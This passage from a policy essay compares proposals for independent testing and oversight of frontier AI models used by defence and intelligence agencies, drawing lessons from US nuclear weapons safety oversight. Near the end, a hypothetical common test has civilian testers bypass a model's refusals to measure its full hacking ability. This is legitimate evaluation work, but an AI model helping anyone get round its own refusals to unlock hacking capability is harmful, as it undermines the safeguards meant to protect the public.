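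The centres have cleared staff and secure facilities, and they take no money from developers. Liu concludes that they would have no stake in the result. That seems right about developers, but the Pentagon sponsors the centres and uses the models. The written report may be the plan's best feature, because an inspector general or a congressional committee could compare it with the director's decision. Liu estimates the first year would cost $30–75 million, two to five times CAISI's operating budget. The plan covers new models and would not examine how any agency uses them.

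Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of tester in July. It would resemble FINRA, the body that American stockbrokers fund to regulate themselves under a government agency's supervision. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deployment in the United States. The White House was reviewing a similar proposal that month, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026).

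Two of these three authors have worked on the problem in government, Nguyen as the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi as NIST's chief AI adviser. They compare industry funding to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. They also warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

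The risk of leaks is a strong objection to any new tester. In response, Nguyen and colleagues would divide the results into three tiers from the first day. The public would get unclassified ratings, the developer would get confidential findings, and only cleared officials would see the details of dangerous capabilities. A small cleared group would pass on what intelligence agencies know about threats, so that the agencies could improve the tests without writing them. This arrangement limits what most people can leak. The testers still need access to the models, though sending prompts to a copy on the developer's servers is much safer than holding the parameters.

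It is unclear whether the proposal would cover the ministry's version, because nobody has decided whether "deployment" would include a classified network. An industry-funded body would also be an odd choice to investigate an intelligence agency, and its supporters do not propose giving it that role.

Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, also argue for independent oversight, now that many people view frontier models as strategic national assets. That status makes outside checks more important, since more depends on the models. But it also gives governments a reason to refuse them, because states rarely let outsiders inspect what they consider their best weapon.

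### A ban and a new department

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is the most drastic proposal in Congress. According to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, it would permanently ban superintelligence, roughly AI that far exceeds human abilities, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits.

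A ban on a capability could in principle work in both the civilian and national security domains, because it would apply regardless of who owns the model. It would have to bind government laboratories as well as companies, and the department's inspectors would need clearance to enter those laboratories. The department would also answer to the president, who commands the armed forces, so it might police companies strictly and the Pentagon hardly at all. The ban itself would not affect models below the banned level, including any that an army uses today to find targets.

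Defence officials would say that the United States cannot safely stop while China continues. This is a serious objection to a ban or a long pause, because a rival could train a model in secret and Washington might not find out in time. It is weaker against testing, because an independent tester could work alongside the Pentagon's own testers without adding much delay. A law could also let a minister use an untested model in an emergency, with a review afterwards.

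### What could Europe add?

In January 2021 the European Parliament called for an EU legal framework on AI that would include military use. Three months later the Commission proposed the AI Act, which exempted military systems. A parallel framework for defence would cover those systems, but the EU treaties make a strong one difficult to create. They rule out ordinary legislation in foreign and security policy, which includes defence. Governments normally have to agree unanimously, and the Court of Justice has very little jurisdiction. The likely result would be a political agreement that leaves each government to enforce its own compliance.

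The EU has more power over projects it funds. The 2021 law on the European Defence Fund bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over strikes on people, with an exception for defensive countermeasures. The ban is binding, but like the US rules on biology, it is a condition of public funding, so it doesn't apply when a national ministry buys a system with its own money.

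Amending the AI Act would be simpler. The legislature could add a sentence to Article 2 confirming that the duties on model providers apply regardless of who uses the model. That would settle the doubt about Chapter V and make it harder for a provider to treat the ministry's version as exempt.

The sovereignty objection would probably still keep the AI Office off a classified network. A cleared national body could instead run the AI Office's test on the ministry's version of the model and send back only the score. Some governments would refuse, because the AI Office would learn something about their capabilities even from the score. Oversight of the ministry's use of the model would remain with national bodies such as the Dutch CTIVD.

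### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

International efforts are at an earlier stage. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

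The useful part of the call is its promise of alerts, which would give a signatory's armed forces a reason to warn others if they discovered a dangerous fault in a commercial model. But thephrase "where appropriate" lets each signatory decide that testing a classified system is not appropriate.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. He cannot compel them to do so. The General Assembly limited the scientific panel on AI it set up in August 2025 to the non-military domain, which suggests that bringing military AI into a global framework will be hard.

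International inspectors have sometimes entered military sites, so the obstacle is not absolute. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit commercial chemical plants and have also watched armies destroy their declared stockpiles, including that of the United States, which finished in July 2023. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a narrower task, which is mainly to check that states without nuclear weapons do not use civilian nuclear material to make bombs. Its standard agreements let a state withdraw material from inspection for certain military uses, such as submarine reactors.

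The difference comes largely from what the treaties prohibit. Chemical weapons inspectors can enter an army depot because no member state may keep these weapons. States have not agreed to give up military AI and show no sign of doing so, so a nuclear-style arrangement with a military exemption is more likely.

### How the United States came to oversee its weapons sites

The domestic history of nuclear oversight is more encouraging. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power while also making the country's nuclear weapons. Critics argued that it was too lenient with an industry it was trying to build. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave responsibility for civilian nuclear safety to a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

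The weapons sites stayed outside independent regulation. They went to an agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977, which both produced the material for bombs and judged the safety of its own work. By the 1980s, waste was leaking from tanks at Hanford in Washington state, and several sites had contaminated the land and water around them. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, people noticed that one of Hanford's reactors, like the one at Chernobyl, used graphite and lacked a standard containment building. Cleaning up the weapons sites will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

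In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. It has five seats, which the president fills with the Senate's consent, and about 100 staff. Many of the staff have high-level clearances, and some work permanently at the main sites. The board can inspect facilities, demand documents, hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but it cannot fine anyone or shut anything down. It makes recommendations, and the energy secretary must accept or reject each one in writing. The board normally publishes both the recommendation and the secretary's response. If it finds a severe or imminent threat to the public, it also sends the recommendation to the president.

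The board's recommendations have achieved more than one might expect. In 1994 it warned that plutonium was stored unsafely at plants that had stopped production, and the department began a large programme to stabilise it. In 2009 it warned that an earthquake and fire at the plutonium facility in Los Alamos could expose people outside the site to more than 100 times the department's guideline dose. The department reduced the amount of material at risk and strengthened the building. Because a public rejection is embarrassing and Congress reads it, secretaries have accepted most of the board's recommendations, at least in part.

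The department can accept a recommendation and still act slowly. In 2000 the board had to issue a second recommendation about the leftover material because the department had fallen behind. Oversight can also miss problems. The board had authority over both Los Alamos and an underground waste store in New Mexico, but in February 2014 a badly packed drum from Los Alamos burst in the store, contaminating more than 20 workers and closing the site for nearly three years.

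The board also depends on the goodwill of the people it oversees. In 2017 its chairman privately proposed that the White House abolish it. In 2018 an Energy Department order restricted the board's access to sites and information, and Congress had to pass a law the following year to restore it. In 2025 vacancies left the board without a quorum.

The nuclear board oversees the weapons factories, but the law excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from its functions, and it has no say in whether the country should build them. An AI board modeled on it could test the ministry's version of a model and publish recommendations. Like a CDC-style inspector, it would narrow the testing gap but leave the inspection gap, unless Congress gave it a broader job than the nuclear board has.

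An AI board would also have a harder task in some respects. A plutonium plant stays in one place and changes slowly, whereas a ministry could install a new model on several networks within weeks. People living near Hanford had a reason to press Congress for action, but people wrongly flagged by a surveillance model may never know it.

### Do elected governments and courts already suffice?

Defenders of the present arrangement can argue that another body is unnecessary because ministers answer to voters, legislatures control budgets and courts can stop unlawful acts. An unelected board with a veto over military tools would face the same complaint as Anthropic's contract limits. But the nuclear board has no veto, so the secretary still decides and only has to explain the decision.

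The existing checks work to some extent, because Congress has an investigator that can get access to the Pentagon's AI projects and publish what it finds. In October 2026 this investigator, the Government Accountability Office, reported that the projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included weapons for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage.

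The same report also supports the case for a permanent board. The watchdog audits hundreds of programmes across the government and cannot monitor each one continuously. The guidelines are the Pentagon's own, so it can rewrite them. Courts can act only when someone sues, and the dispute over Claude reached them because a rich company had a contract to lose. A standing board would give legislators and judges better information, which seems a more modest and defensible purpose than replacing them.

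### One body or two?

A single body could test every version of a model and inspect both civilian and military users. This would avoid gaps in oversight between agencies, and a country with few good testers would not have to divide them among several agencies.

The Atomic Energy Commission's main fault was promoting the industry it regulated. Its history is sometimes cited as a warning against combining functions, but it is less relevant to whether one regulator can cover both civilian and military sites. The CDC does that for dangerous pathogens. The Energy Department came close to trying it in the 1990s, when it considered putting its sites under outside regulators and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran trial inspections at three of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission thought the arrangement workable, but the department decided the benefits did not justify the cost and dropped the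 idea in 1999.

The alternative is for two bodies to use the same model test. A civilian tester, such as CAISI or the AI Office, would examine the public version of a model. A board with security clearances would examine the security agencies' versions and, if the law allowed, how the agencies use them.

| | One body | Two bodies with a common test |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely way to lose a finding | Secrecy spreads from military work to civilian results | One body does not tell the other |
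| If a spy gets in | Access to everything | Access to half, but there are two places to attack |
| If the security agencies capture it | Both domains lose their check | The civilian check survives |
| Credibility with the public and allies | Weaker, since much of its work is secret | Stronger for the civilian body |
| Legal obstacle in the United States | A statute with power over agencies and companies | A statute for the board and for the exchange of results |
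| Legal obstacle in the EU | Probably the treaties | National laws, plus terms for sharing scores |

A common test would require both bodies to use the same tasks, tools, scoring and amount of computation. Suppose the test has 200 hacking tasks. The fictional provider's public model completes 30, because it refuses most of the rest. When the civilian testers bypass its refusals, it completes 120. The board then finds that the ministry's version completes 124. The two versions have nearly the same ability, and the difference users notice comes almost entirely from the refusals.

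If the ministry's version instead completed 160 tasks, either its fine-tuning had added new skills or the civilian testers had not brought out the public model's full ability. The second explanation would matter to every hospital and power company that relies on the public rating. The board could prompt the civilian testers to look again by sending them a single number, without revealing what the ministry does with the model. It could also keep some classified tasks of its own. Tech Policy Press suggests something similar for the NSA's review, where a public screen would tell developers whether they are covered and a classified benchmark would be used behind it.

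Two bodies seem the better choice for most countries, because a board with security clearances can examine classified work that is closed to the AI Office, while a civilian tester is freer to publish its results. The arrangement would fail if sharing results were voluntary, because the security side would have strong reasons to keep valuable findings to itself. The law would need to require the board to pass on the score and ministers to give written reasons if they blocked its release.

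The order in which the institutions are created also matters. In 1974 Congress set up civilian nuclear oversight, but it didn't do the same for the military side until 14 years later, after a great deal of land had been contaminated. The AI Act has put the EU in roughly the position of the United States after 1974, with a civilian regulator for models and no equivalent for the ministries that use them.
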